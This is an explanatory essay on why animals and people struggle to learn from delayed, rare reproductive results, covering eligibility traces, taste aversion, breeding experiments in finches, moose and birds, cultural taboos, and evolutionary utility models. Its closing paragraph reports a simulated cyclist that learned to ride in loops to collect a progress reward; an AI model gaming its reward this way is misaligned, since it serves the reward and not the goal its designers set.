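Animal brains have something like an eligibility trace, but it is very short. The review *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* describes an experiment by Yagishita and colleagues on the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in learning from reward. The researchers stimulated a single connection between two neurons and made the receiving neuron fire immediately afterwards, ten times in about a second. After various delays, they triggered the release of dopamine, a chemical that many neuroscientists regard as the brain's prediction-error signal. *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity* (Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues, 2020) reports that dopamine enlarges the connection, which generally strengthens it, only if the dopamine arrives within a few seconds. *Reward Prediction-Error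 Fidelity* puts the window at about 0.3 to 2 seconds.

Whole animals can learn across longer gaps. According to *A behavioural correlate of the synaptic eligibility trace in the nucleus accumbens*, animals learn to lick or press a lever when the reward comes 1 to 3 seconds later, and to approach something when the reward comes 10 to 60 seconds later. If nothing marks the interval, the effect of a reward on learning halves with every some tens of seconds of delay, according to *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD*. If it halved every 30 seconds, a five-minute delay would leave about a thousandth of the effect.

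Signals during the interval can let an animal learn across a longer one. A light that always comes on before food becomes rewarding itself, just as situation 10 acquired a value and could then pass credit to situation 9. A rat can learn a long route to food this way, but it has to reach the food repeatedly before the signals along the way become rewarding.

### Why a rat can blame its last meal

Taste aversion is the main exception to these short limits. In a classic experiment published in 1966, the psychologist John Garcia, with Ervin and Koelling, gave rats sweet water and then, after various delays, injected them with a drug that made them sick. Garcia (1981) recalled that delays of up to 30 minutes, hundreds of times longer than the dopamine window, had little effect on the strength of the aversion. Later researchers produced aversions with a single illness several hours after the meal.

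Rats connect nausea with only some of the things that came before it. In another experiment from 1966, Garcia and Koelling gave rats sweet water that also set off a light and a noise whenever they licked it. They made some rats ill and gave others an electric shock, then tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet taste, while the shocked rats avoided the light and noise. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* notes that the original study lacked important controls, which later research supplied.

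*A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback* (Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues, 2025) reports how mice connect a flavour with an illness that follows it. The researchers let mice drink a grape-flavoured liquid and made them ill after half an hour. Two days later, mice that had first tasted the flavour on the day of the illness avoided it, while mice that had drunk it without harm on four earlier days still preferred it to water.

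The researchers then recorded neurons in the central amygdala, a region that helps animals learn about threats. The new flavour activated 34% of these neurons, and water activated 11%. The flavour neurons went quiet after the drink, so they did not bridge the delay before sickness by staying active. When the researchers later stimulated the nerve cells that carry sickness signals from the gut, the flavour neurons became active again, but most of the water neurons did not. The neurons that sickness signals reactivated most strongly also responded more strongly to the flavour days later. *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning* (Fleming, Pauli and colleagues, 2026) describes an additional, possible slower trace. Some of the same sickness-signalling cells release acetylcholine, a chemical that makes amygdala neurons more responsive for long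 enough to help link the meal with the illness.

A mouse can learn from a delayed result because its brain is built to link nausea to food, especially new food. It may have done thousands of things in the half-hour before it became ill, but it tasted only one new thing, so this inborn link leaves only one likely cause. The link could evolve because spoiled and poisonous foods have made animals ill for millions of generations. It will sometimes be wrong, as when an infection caused the nausea, but the mistake usually makes the animal avoid only one kind of food.

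A mother whose child dies has no comparable guide to which of her choices to blame.

### Does it matter that rewards are rare?

Repetition matters less than psychologists had assumed, at least over minutes. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water about a second after a short tone. Mice that waited 60 seconds between one reward and the next tone needed 94 pairings on average to learn this, while mice that waited 600 seconds needed only 8.8. Both groups needed about the same total training time, so giving the first group about ten times as many rewards did not speed up learning.

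The same rule held for gaps from 30 to 600 seconds, with mice learning in proportion to the time since the last reward. Having fewer rewards in a day did not alone explain this, because mice that received only six a day at 60-second gaps learned no faster than those that received fifty. Burke and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which the animal, on receiving a reward, learns by looking back for what came before it. The versions of temporal-difference learning they tested did not reproduce the pattern.

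Mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart, but this doesn't show that a woman who has a child every three years would learn an enormous amount from each one. The rule weakened when the gap reached an hour, as mice needed 3.6 pairings of tone and sugar where the rule predicted 1.3. More importantly, these experiments varied only the time between rewards. The sugar still came about a second after every tone, whereas a forager's results are late and unreliable as well as far apart.

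### Four obstacles, and which of them are fatal together

Learners can overcome delay, rarity, noise or the lack of a second attempt when only one of these obstacles is present.

| Obstacle | How a learner can overcome it alone | What the remedy needs |
|---|---|---|
| Delay: the result comes long after the choice | Link it to a small set of likely causes, as with taste and nausea | A way to rule out most earlier events |
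| Rarity: results are few | Learn more from each one, as the mice did | Reliable results with a clear cause |
| Noise: luck and other choices affect the result | Average many results | Many comparable attempts |
| No repetition: the learner has one attempt | Learn at once, as from touching a hot stone | A quick result with an obvious cause |

A mouse can learn from food poisoning even though the illness is delayed, rare and not repeated, because it has an inborn tendency to blame what it ate. Reproductive outcomes are also noisy, which makes the other obstacles insurmountable. Overcoming noise requires averaging many results, but a woman with six children has too few, since a fair test of even a sizeable advantage would take hundreds of women. Noise and rarity would therefore prevent her from learning even if each result came immediately. Delay makes the problem worse because every extra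 year adds choices that might have caused the result, and she cannot live her life again with just one choice changed.

An animal has a much better chance of tracing a reproductive result to a choice if it breeds many times, sees each result within weeks, and can change one thing, such as its nest site, before it tries again.

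## Do any animals or people learn from breeding results?

Some birds and large mammals change their behaviour after they breed successfully or fail. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers decide which parents succeed, because parents that fail naturally may also be weaker, younger or living in a worse place.

### Zebra finches and their nest material

Zebra finches are small Australian songbirds in which the male builds the nest. In *If it ain't broke don't fix it*, Camacho-Alpízar, Eckersley and colleagues gave coconut fibre to 27 pairs that had never built a nest. They let 14 pairs raise their chicks and took the eggs from the other 13 a week after incubation began. The failed pairs kept their empty nests for as many days as the successful pairs kept theirs, so both groups spent the same amount of time with the fibre.

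For its second nest, each pair had 22.5 grams of fibre and 200 pieces of white cotton string, which was new to it. The researchers added more material if a pair ran low.

| Second nest | Pairs that had raised chicks | Pairs that had lost their eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the first batch of fibre used (median) | 100% | 72% |
| Share of the first batch of string used (median) | 43% | 46% |
| Fibre used (mean) | 22.9 g | 17.5 g |
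| String used (mean) | 90 pieces | 103 pieces |

The successful pairs clearly favoured fibre over string, with an effect size of 0.79 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 is the maximum. Among the failed pairs the effect was 0.42, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.15 to 0.85, so they may have had no preference or a strong one. In the more informative direct comparison between the groups, successful pairs used about one standard deviation more fibre than failed pairs, though with only 27 pairs the true difference could be from 0.16 to 1.85 standard deviations.

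The failed pairs used about as much string as the successful pairs but less fibre, so their nests were smaller. Losing the eggs may have made them build less without making them like fibre any less.

Muth and Healy tested the effect of colour alone in 2011, in an experiment Felicity Muth describes in Scientific American's *Building on experience*. She offered each male green and brown hay and noted which he took on his first ten trips to the nest. Almost every male took only one colour. Each pair then had to build a whole nest from one colour, and only some pairs got the male's favourite. Muth let half the pairs raise chicks, took the eggs from the rest, and tested the males again.

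| Colour of the nest | Result | Colour the male preferred afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| His favourite | Chicks fledged | The same favourite |
| His favourite | Eggs lost | The same favourite |
| The other colour | Chicks fledged | The colour he had built with |
| The other colour | Eggs lost | The original favourite |

Only one of the four groups changed its preference. Males that succeeded with an unwanted colour came to prefer it, but males that failed with their favourite still preferred it. Failure is harder to learn from because it doesn't reveal what went wrong, whereas success means that everything about the nest was at least good enough. Finches also respond to failure inconsistently. Camacho-Alpízar and colleagues cite another experiment in which pairs that failed naturally put more material into their next nest. They suggest that the response may depend on the cause of the failure,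 since vanished eggs resemble predation.

Muth had decided which eggs would survive, and the colour of the hay had no effect. The males still attributed the result to the colour, much as a mouse blames a new flavour for an illness that researchers caused with an injection. The experiment shows that a finch can use a breeding result, but not that it can work out what caused the result.

Finches may ignore the breeding result when they have a quicker signal. In *Physical cognition* (Bailey, Morgan and colleagues, 2014), 24 males built complete nests from either stiff or flexible string. The 18 that raised chicks later chose stiff string for 88% of their pieces, and the six that failed chose it for 92%. The males that had raised chicks did not favour the type of string they had used.

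The males had learned from the building itself. In an earlier trial, males that had begun a nest with flexible string chose stiff string 88% of the time afterwards, while those that had begun with stiff string chose it about half the time. Stiff string was also the better material, since a roofed nest took fewer pieces of it. A male can tell within minutes whether string holds its shape, but he cannot learn by handling hay whether green is better than brown. That may be why the chicks mattered in one experiment and not in the other. However, Bailey and colleagues did not control which pairs succeeded, and six failures are too few to rule out a modest effect.

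### Moose that lose a calf

People had exterminated the wolves and grizzly bears around the southern part of Yellowstone National Park decades before wolves returned in the late 1990s. Before the wolves reached his study area, the biologist Joel Berger put radio collars on 20 female moose and tested whether they still recognised predators. According to Wheeler, in *The Bullwinkle Experiment*, Berger played them recordings of wolf howls and raven calls and timed how long they stopped feeding. He also played running water and buzzing insects as controls. The moose ignored the howls and the raven calls, but moose in Alaska, where wolves had never disappeared, reacted to both.

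The Wyoming moose had had little reason to be afraid. At the Wyoming site with the lowest calf survival, nine calves in ten lived through their first year, compared with four in ten in one Alaskan river basin, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Of Moose, Ravens, and Memories of Sharp Teeth*.

*Recolonizing carnivores and naive prey* (Berger, Swenson and Persson, 2001) reported that moose mothers who lost young to returning wolves became hypersensitive to wolf howls. The Wildlife Conservation Society's *Yellowstone Moose Have Lost Some Spring in Their Step* (2001) reported a fivefold increase in sensitivity. Moose in predator-free areas had been six times less likely than Alaskan moose to recognise the sounds and smells of predators, so losing a calf removed most of that gap. Berger thought losing even one calf might be enough to cause the change.

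This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the finches because researchers did not control which mothers lost calves. A mother whose calf dies may live where wolves are common, and she may have heard more howls for that reason alone. The control sounds show that she was not simply startled by noise, but they do not rule out the effect of hearing more howls. According to Live Science (2007), prey animals in later tests largely ignored howler monkey calls, which rise and fall like a wolf's howl, so their response is fairly specific to predators.

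A wolf attack also gives a mother far more information than a count of her young would. She may see or smell the wolves and try to drive them off, and the calf dies within minutes or hours. A failed attack might have taught her the same lesson, so we do not know whether the calf's death affected what she learned.

She may also have been prepared to learn it. Wheeler reports that the Jackson Hole moose reacted to the smell of grizzly bears, which had been missing from the area for about 50 years, and even to the droppings of Siberian tigers. Berger speculated that these were inherited responses to past predators, but warned that it was too early to be sure.

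Two Swedish studies looked at how mothers behave in the year after losing a calf. Hunters there must shoot a calf before its mother, so the mother survives and can learn from the loss. *Naivety dies with the calf* followed 51 females for up to ten years. Those that had lost a calf to hunters stayed further from houses during the three busiest weeks of the next hunting season. They moved closer to roads at night, when hunting is banned. Whether a female had lost a calf the year before often explained her movements better than her age did.

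These changes did not clearly help. Older females, with more chances to learn, were no better at keeping a single calf alive through the hunting season, although they were better at keeping twins alive.

Dijkgraaf, Stenbacka and colleagues (2024), in *Bear in mind!*, measured how far 73 females moved between one year's calving area and the next. During the first week after birth, females whose calf had survived the year before stayed about 1.5 kilometres from their earlier place, and those whose calf had disappeared for unknown reasons stayed about 2 kilometres away. Mothers that had lost calves to bears also moved about 2 kilometres, but 11 such cases were too few to distinguish the difference from chance. The exact birthplace did not depend on the previous calf's fate.

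### Birds that stay or leave

Many birds return to a nest site after a success and look elsewhere after a failure, a habit that biologists call win-stay, lose-switch. For example, *Assessment of individual and conspecific reproductive success as determinants of breeding dispersal* reports that female tree swallows were more likely to move after failing. *Neighbours' Breeding Success and the Sex Ratio of Their Offspring* reports that, in a combined analysis of 35 monogamous species, birds changed partners more often after breeding badly, but the overall relationship was weak.

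A bird can learn more by looking at other nests. Black-legged kittiwakes nest in crowded colonies, where they can see how their neighbours are doing. Boulinier, McCoy and colleagues (2008), in *Public information affects breeding dispersal in a colonial bird*, manipulated the breeding success of marked kittiwakes and of the birds nesting around them. Among birds that had all lost their eggs, those whose neighbours were raising chicks spent more time at their empty nests, and more of them came back the next year, than those whose neighbours had also failed. Since all these birds had failed themselves, they must have been responding to what happened around them.

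*Breeding failure induces large scale prospecting movements in the black-legged kittiwake* reports another experiment, in which researchers manipulated the birds' breeding success and then tracked them by satellite. Failure caused kittiwakes to make long trips to other breeding sites.

In *Public information and breeding habitat selection in a wild bird population*, Doligez, Danchin and Clobert (2002) moved nestlings of collared flycatchers, small woodland birds, between plots on the Swedish island of Gotland. Some plots ended up with large broods and others with only a few chicks. Wong's *Birds Assess Locals' Success before Moving into the Neighborhood* reports that newcomers preferred to settle in the plots with many chicks, but that the resident parents there had too many chicks to feed, saw them grow thin, and tended to leave.

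The newcomers judged plots by the number of chicks, which the researchers had changed, so they were attracted to plots where the chicks were in worse condition. The number of chicks is normally a reliable sign of a good place, but in this case it was misleading. *Blue Tits Use Fledgling Quantity And Quality As Public Information* reports a similar experiment, in which moving nestlings also made their number and condition change in opposite directions, and the birds used both as cues.

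Other species make less use of their neighbours. The tree swallows moved after their own failures, but the researchers found no evidence that the neighbours' success made any difference. For *Western Bluebirds (Sialia mexicana) Use Public Information for Prospecting*, Jomaa, Pham and colleagues (2026) put up 200 nest boxes in ten Californian vineyards and simulated the presence and success of other bluebirds in five of them. The bluebirds used these signs when exploring possible sites, but not when choosing a nest.

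Timing can also make breeding results impossible to observe. In species where all the pairs breed at the same time, the young have left by the time other birds come to look (Nocera, Forbes and Giraldeau 2005, *Inadvertent social information in breeding site selection of natal dispersing birds*), so those birds cannot see how many chicks each nest produced.

### How much can a bird learn from one nest?

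An example with invented numbers shows why a single result can be useful to a bird. Half of all nest sites are safe and half are dangerous, and a site stays the same from year to year. Nests succeed 70% of the time in safe sites and 20% of the time in dangerous ones. The bird stays if its site seems safe and moves to a random site if it doesn't. In the last row, it judges the site safe if at least five of the ten nests succeed, counting its own.

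| What the bird goes by | Chance of misjudging the site | Chance of success next year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 45% |
| Its own nest | 25% | 51% |
| Its own nest and nine others nearby | 4% | 56% |

A bird could do better still by moving to a place where at least five of ten nests had succeeded, which would give it a 68% chance. A young bird that has never bred could do the same, even though it has no results of its own. Danchin, Boulinier and Massot (1998), in *Conspecific reproductive success and breeding habitat selection*, concluded that both first-time breeders and experienced adults rely on the success of others.

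One result is useful here because the site makes such a large difference. If nests succeeded 50% of the time in safe sites and 45% in dangerous ones, a bird judging a site by its own nest would be wrong 47.5% of the time, hardly better than chance. Most of the forager's choices are more like this, because each has only a small effect on whether her children live. The rule would also be useless if sites changed at random every year, because last year's result would not help predict this year's.

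### What the animals have in common

These animals can learn from breeding because their situation avoids most of the obstacles that face the forager.

| Animal | Usual opportunities | Time from choice to result | What the parent can see | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra finch | Several nests in a life | About six weeks from building to fledging | Chicks leaving the nest, or missing eggs | Nest material |
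| Moose and wolves | A calf in most years | Minutes to hours after an attack begins | A calf killed nearby | Response to howls |
| Moose and hunters | A calf in most years | Days to months | A calf missing or shot | Distance from houses and roads |
| Kittiwake | One nest a year for many years | Weeks | Its own nest and its neighbours' nests | Whether it returns to the site |
| Collared flycatcher | Usually one nest a year | Weeks | Chicks in its own and other nests | Which plot it settles in |

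The parents also change very little of their behaviour after a breeding result. A finch that raises chicks in a brown nest might later choose brown hay, but nobody has shown that it returns to the food it ate that month or the perch it slept on. Something in the animal limits the possible explanations before the result arrives. Evolution presumably favoured finches that linked the result to nest materials, and moose that linked it to predators, because these often do affect the survival of young.

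None of these animals responds to the number of its descendants. The finches responded to whether chicks left the nest, and the researchers took the young birds away soon afterwards. A moose that loses a calf doesn't know about the grandcalves that calf might have produced. The flycatcher experiment separates the signal from fitness more directly because Doligez and colleagues moved chicks between nests. A parent with a large brood was partly raising other birds' young, but it responded to the state of the nest as if all the chicks were its own.

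Hatched and fledged young are therefore early steps toward fitness, as food is, though they are closer to it. A bird that learned only from its number of chicks would lay too many eggs if the extra chicks were too thin to survive the winter.

### What a village can learn

People can learn from the experience of others, including people who died long ago. *The evolution of cultural adaptations* (2010), by the anthropologists Joseph and Natalie Henrich, describes food taboos on Fiji's Yasawa Island that forbid pregnant and breastfeeding women from eating certain sea animals, including sharks, moray eels, barracuda and sea turtles.

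Many of these species can be poisonous. Tiny organisms on coral reefs make a toxin that builds up through the food chain, so large predatory fish carry the most. People who eat these fish may get ciguatera poisoning, which causes vomiting, weakness and tingling. The toxin can also reach a baby in the womb or through breast milk. Henrich and Henrich calculated that the taboos reduce a woman's chance of fish poisoning by 30% during pregnancy and 60% during breastfeeding.

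No woman could work out these rules from her own few births, and even a whole village would struggle. If eating the forbidden species raised the chance of losing a baby from 15% to 25% (invented numbers), a fair test would take about 250 pregnancies in which the mother ate it and 250 in which she didn't. A village with 40 mothers who each have six pregnancies would produce 240 in a generation, so it would need about two generations of perfect records, and the women would have to choose their fish at random.

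Villagers do not keep such records and may not need them, because ciguatera usually makes adults ill within a day and the whole village can see who ate what. People could learn from these illnesses that large reef fish are risky and apply the lesson most strictly to pregnant women. In that case the signal was sickness, as in taste aversion, and the taboos protected babies without anyone learning from births. Henrich and Henrich's figures show that the taboos work, but not which signal first produced them.

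The women could follow the taboos without understanding them. Henrich and Henrich found that women learned the taboos from family and from older women known locally for their knowledge. Some gave reasons unrelated to toxins, such as that eating shark would give the baby rough skin. Some taboos covered species that were not especially dangerous, as we would expect if people copy a whole set of rules without knowing which ones matter. Cosmides and Tooby warned that relatives may teach rules that suit themselves, but a pregnant woman and her baby's grandmother both gain if the baby lives.

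Copying can improve a custom over time even if nobody measures its effect. Suppose that 10% of mothers follow a practice that gives them 10% more surviving children, and that each girl copies one mother from the older generation, with each mother's chance of being copied proportional to her number of surviving children. The practice would reach half of all mothers after about 23 generations, or 670 years. In a small village, luck might easily wipe it out before then. If it survives, its small advantage accumulates despite the luck in each family, as in natural selection.

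### Whose success do people copy?

This process produces customs that raise fitness only if people copy those with more surviving descendants. They seem more often to copy people who are skilled, respected, wealthy or old. In the Fijian villages, people chose which women to copy by their reputation for knowledge. For much of human history, people with these qualities may also have had many surviving children, but that is not necessarily the case.

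*Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) followed 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, along with their descendants. People with fewer children had richer and better-educated descendants over four generations, especially if they were already well off, but they did not have more descendants in the long run. Someone who copied the richest and best-educated families would have learned to have a small family.

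People also copy family size from strangers, including fictional characters. In Brazil, the television network Globo reached different areas at different times, and its soap operas showed families much smaller than those of most viewers. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) used census data from 1970 to 1991 to compare areas with and without Globo's signal, and found that women had fewer children where they could receive it. The effect was strongest among poorer women. Those women could not have known how many grandchildren a soap opera character would have had, and the number would not have made them less likely to imitate her.

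## Does the missing signal force evolution to supply proximal rewards?

Copying other people can spread a useful custom, but a newborn still needs some inborn guidance about what to want and whom to copy. Evolution can supply this guidance in at least five ways, only one of which is a reward. Most animals combine several.

| What the individual inherits | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed response | A gull chick pecks at a red spot | The same response must have been right for generation after generation |
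| A proximal reward | Sweet food gives pleasure | A sign that comes soon after the behaviour and has long gone along with fitness |
| A starting value, meaning a first estimate that experience can correct | A moose that has never met a bear may be wary of its smell | Real rewards or harms later in life that confirm or correct the estimate |
| A readiness to learn some links | A mouse blames an illness on a new flavour | Events to learn from, and a link that has held for a long time |
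| A desire for descendants, plus foresight | A grandmother digs tubers because she expects them to keep a grandchild alive | Knowledge of causes, enough brainpower to plan, and genes that can produce such a desire |

Fixed responses work without any learning, but an animal with many options would need a great many. The economist Arthur Robson compared two ways for genes to make an animal choose well between any two foods. They could specify the right choice for every pair, or they could give each food a score and let the animal take the higher one. With 100 foods, the animal needs 4,950 instructions or 100 scores. Robson (2001) argued in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* that scores also let an animal respond well to choices its ancestors never met. Economists call such a scale utility, the quantity that a person's choices tend to maximize.

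Robson's companion paper, *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), models an animal choosing between food sources whose yields it does not know, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. If the animal values each rate of eating by the number of offspring it can expect from eating at that rate, a simple rule of thumb leads it to the better source, whatever the yields are. Robson also proved the converse, that an animal whose rule works for all possible yields must choose as if its rewards matched those values. The proof concerns the animal's choices and does not show whether it feels any pleasure.

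### Why not want only children?

Selection favours eating only because eating leads to offspring, so Robson asked why the animal should not value offspring directly and treat food as a means. He answered that each individual has too few offspring to learn from, which he called a small sample problem.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare two options. Option A brings one offspring with probability ⅓ and two with probability ⅔. Option B reverses these probabilities, so A brings 25% more offspring on average. An individual who doesn't know this tries each option once, then commits to whichever gave more, choosing at random if they tie. She commits to the worse option a third of the time. Five trials of each would still leave her wrong about 14% of the time, and few women have ten children. Someone born preferring A always chooses the better option.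 Not counting the trials, a family line with this inborn preference would double in size relative to a line of experimenters about every ten generations.

Every result in this example is immediate, so delay plays no part. If the experimenter already understood why A was better, she could care only about offspring and still choose A every time.

### Rayo and Robson's four scenarios

In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (2012), the economist Luis Rayo and Robson work out when it would be best to want only offspring. They compare evolution to an employer who cannot speak to an employee but can decide what the employee will want. The comparison is shorthand for a long process in which people with different inherited desires left different numbers of descendants.

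In Rayo and Robson's model, a person takes an action *x*, and her fitness *y* depends on that action and on the state of the world, *σ*. Two kinds of information bear on *σ*. The first, *s*, is what stays the same over evolutionary time, such as the fact that fatty food is a good source of energy. (Here *s* does not stand for a situation, as it does in the learning formulas.) The second, *t*, consists of local facts that a person can observe, such as where the prey is and how strong it looks. Past selection can reflect *s* but not *t*. A person always knows *t* but may not know *s*, and her desires may not change with every detail of *t*.

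| | Her desires can depend on every local fact | Her desires cannot depend on local facts |
|---|---|---|
| **She knows *s*** | I. Wanting only offspring works, and so does a complete set of fixed responses | II. Wanting only offspring works |
| **She does not know *s*** | III. A complete set of fixed responses works | IV. Wanting offspring plus a bonus for the action works |

Rayo and Robson reject the top row as a description of people. Nobody is born knowing that the match between her immune system and her partner's affects their children's health, yet partners with compatible immune systems appear to smell good. They reject scenario III because it would make a person an automaton with an immense list of instructions. Human desires depend a little on circumstances, however. For example, a cold drink is more pleasant on a hot day. They regard scenario IV as the best approximation.

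Their main theorem is that in scenario IV this utility leads to the best choice:

*U* = *y* + *α*(*x*, *s*)

The person wants offspring, *y*, but also wants the action for its own sake, by an amount *α* that reflects the inherited information. If she maximises the expected value of *U* given what she sees around her, she does exactly what someone who knew both *s* and *t* would do to maximise fitness. The proof assumes that each action has diminishing returns, that a better state of the world raises the return on every action, that good news, whether inherited or observed, makes a better state more likely, and that doing more of one action does not lower the return on another.

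### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the bonus works. Let *x* be the effort a woman puts into getting fatty food, and let her fitness be *y* = *σx* − *x*²/2, where *σ* is the return on each unit of effort and *x*²/2 is the fitness she loses through that effort. The return is *σ* = *s* + *t*, where *s* is the lasting value of fat to the body and *t* is how plentiful game is this season. She can see *t* but knows nothing about *s*, so she takes the return to be *t*.

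Suppose *s* = 3 and *t* = 2, so the true return is 5. If she wants only offspring, she maximises the fitness she expects, 2*x* − *x*²/2, and chooses *x* = 2. Her actual fitness is 5 × 2 − 2 = 8. If she also enjoys fatty food, so that each unit of effort gives her a bonus of 3, she maximises 2*x* − *x*²/2 + 3*x* and chooses *x* = 5. Her fitness is then 25 − 12.5 = 12.5, the highest possible.

The same bonus works in good seasons and bad ones. The table compares it with wanting only offspring and with a fixed response of 5 units of effort.

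| Game this season (*t*) | Fitness if she wants only offspring | Fitness with the fixed response *x* = 5 | Fitness with the bonus 3*x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 22.5 | 24.5 |

The fixed response is right in only one kind of season. She underrates fat by 3 in every season, and the bonus corrects that while leaving her free to hunt more when game is plentiful.

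For a single action, Rayo and Robson's general formula for the bonus is

*α*(*x*, *s*) = −∫₀ˣ E[∂*y*/∂*x* | *t*(*z*)] d*z*

The integral adds up a correction for each level of effort *z* from 0 to *x*. At each level, *t*(*z*) is the local information that would make *z* the best choice, so a fully informed person would see no gain or loss from a little more effort. The expectation in the formula is the net gain that a person who doesn't know *s* would expect from a little more effort. In the example, that person always expects to lose 3 per unit, so the bonus is 3 per unit.

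When *t* = 2, the woman believes that 2 units of effort would give her a fitness of 2 and that 5 units would give her −2.5. She chooses 5 because she likes fatty food, so by her own estimate she gives up 4.5 units of fitness, but she actually gains 4.5. Rayo and Robson note that people with such a utility would sacrifice expected offspring for more food. This looks like a failure to pursue fitness, but it is how the bonus raises fitness. They also prove that wanting only offspring is never best for someone who doesn't know *s*, apart from coincidences such as *s* = 0 here.

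### How strong should a desire be?

The strength of an evolved desire depends on how little the individual knows about the outcome's importance to fitness. In a later version of their paper, Rayo and Robson (2013) call it inaccurate to assume that people want most strongly whatever matters most to fitness.

One of their examples from 2012 makes this exact. The best action is equal to *σ*, fitness falls with the square of the error, and *s* and *t* are both noisy readings of *σ*. The best utility is then

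*U* = *y* − [*λ*/(1 − *λ*)] × (*x* − *s*)²

where *λ* is the inherited reading's share of the total precision. If the inherited reading is three times as precise as the woman's own, *λ* is ¾ and the penalty for departing from it has a weight of 3. She ends up three-quarters of the way from her own reading to the inherited one. If her own reading were perfect, the weight would be 0 and she would want only offspring.

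Rayo and Robson give the example of a hiker on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Rivers are more dangerous overall than polar bears because a hiker has to cross so many, but hikers worry more about bears. An inborn fear of large animals with fangs and claws is a good guide because they have nearly always been worth avoiding. Rivers are often worth crossing, and the hiker can best judge when.

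They use similar reasoning to explain why animals learn some fears more easily than others. Monkeys are not born afraid of snakes, but readily become afraid after watching another monkey react fearfully to one. It is much harder to teach them to fear flowers this way. In the model, a more precise inherited signal makes an individual respond more to what its companions do. A monkey with this inherited readiness still has to see a frightened companion before it becomes afraid of snakes.

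Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) had reached a related conclusion in *Information, evolution and utility* by assuming a different weakness. The people in their model use one rule to turn every kind of evidence into a probability, although some kinds are more reliable than others. They can accept an option, such as eating something, or turn it down, and either choice can lead to success or failure. Samuelson and Swinkels proved that if people judge correctly when the two choices seem equally good, evolution should make them care only about success. Otherwise, a reward or penalty for the act itself improves their choices.

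In one of their examples, a person's chance of success if she eats is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and she judges it accurately. Her chance if she doesn't eat is always ⅓, but her estimate of it is random, also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. On average she overestimates her chance without eating, so she turns down too much food. The best correction is a bonus, a pleasure in eating worth a third as much as success. It raises her success rate from 50% to 52.5%, while knowing the true figure would raise it to 55.6%. This bonus only reduces the harm from poor judgement, whereas Rayo and Robson's removes the harm from ignorance entirely.

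The correction has to suit close decisions, and may have little to do with an act's average value. Courtship needs no pleasure of its own if a person likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it. Samuelson and Swinkels use the same idea to explain why a steak is harder to resist on the grill than in the shop. A hunter can learn a lot about this season's herds but much less about the chance of a famine next year, so his judgement deserves more weight when he decides whether to hunt than when he decides whether to eat. If he feels worse when he leaves a steak in front of him uneaten, he will usually eat it, and he can still decide sensibly whether to hunt.

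### Could evolution have relied on foresight?

In these models, ignorance and poor judgement create the need for proximal rewards. If the woman in the worked example knew that *s* was 3, her desire for offspring would lead her to choose *x* = 5, whether the offspring came next week or in forty years. The bonus would then do harm, because if she still enjoyed fatty food as much, she would choose *x* = 8 and her fitness would fall from 12.5 to 8.

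A missing learning signal does not rule out a distant goal. A man can write a will to provide for his grandchildren, although he has never died and won't see the result. He relies on what he knows about courts, property and his family. Similarly, a forager cannot use the arrival of grandchildren to learn how to have them, but she could want them and use other things she has learned, such as that starving children die, to work out how to get them.

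Wanting grandchildren helps only if a person can predict well which actions will lead to them, and Samuelson and Swinkels explain why evolution could not easily supply the knowledge this requires. Mutations can easily make sexual desire a little stronger or weaker, but they are far less likely to produce a person born knowing that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time, and how that chance varies with age and health. Samuelson and Swinkels estimate that the basic grammar people seem equipped to learn would fill a couple of dozen pages, while a summary of what scientists know about nutrition would fill thousands and would probably still be less useful than taste. They add that a person could not learn such facts quickly enough by trial and error.

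Limited brainpower matters even when a person has all the facts. Robson's example is IBM's chess program Deep Blue. The rules of chess fully specify what each move does, but a program can examine every possibility for only a few moves ahead. It then scores the position by the pieces left and their placement. The programmers could work out these scores from many complete games, based on how much each feature contributed to winning. Robson compares the total score to utility, and the example shows how valuing intermediate things can help an agent with a distant goal. The program will still give up its queen for a forced checkmate.

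*Thoughts About how RLHF and Related "Prosaic" Approaches Could be Used*, an online discussion of training AI systems on human ratings (RLHF), raises the same puzzle about human desires. The original post argues that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness for their genes to attach a desire to. A commenter replies that early humans could count their grandchildren, which would have been a good enough measure, and suggests several reasons why evolution did not make that count their main goal. Planning for grandchildren may have taken too much thought, or people may not have been clever enough to do it well. Evolution may have been limited to adjusting existing desires, or there may be no gene whose variants make a person want grandchildren more. Nobody in the discussion tests these explanations, and several could be true at once.

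Many people want grandchildren, so foresight probably plays some part in human reproduction. In 2012 Rayo and Robson did not think evolution had to rely on the bonus in their model. They wrote that more direct methods would work in principle, and that the use of the bonus instead may be "harmless phylogenetic happenstance", a harmless accident of ancestry. But those methods would need inborn knowledge or an enormous list of responses, so they may not have been feasible in practice.

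### Can extra rewards leave the goal unchanged?

Computer scientists also add rewards, a practice called reward shaping, when a final result comes too late to teach a learner quickly. Badly chosen rewards can change what the learner does. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal and rewarded it for making progress. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

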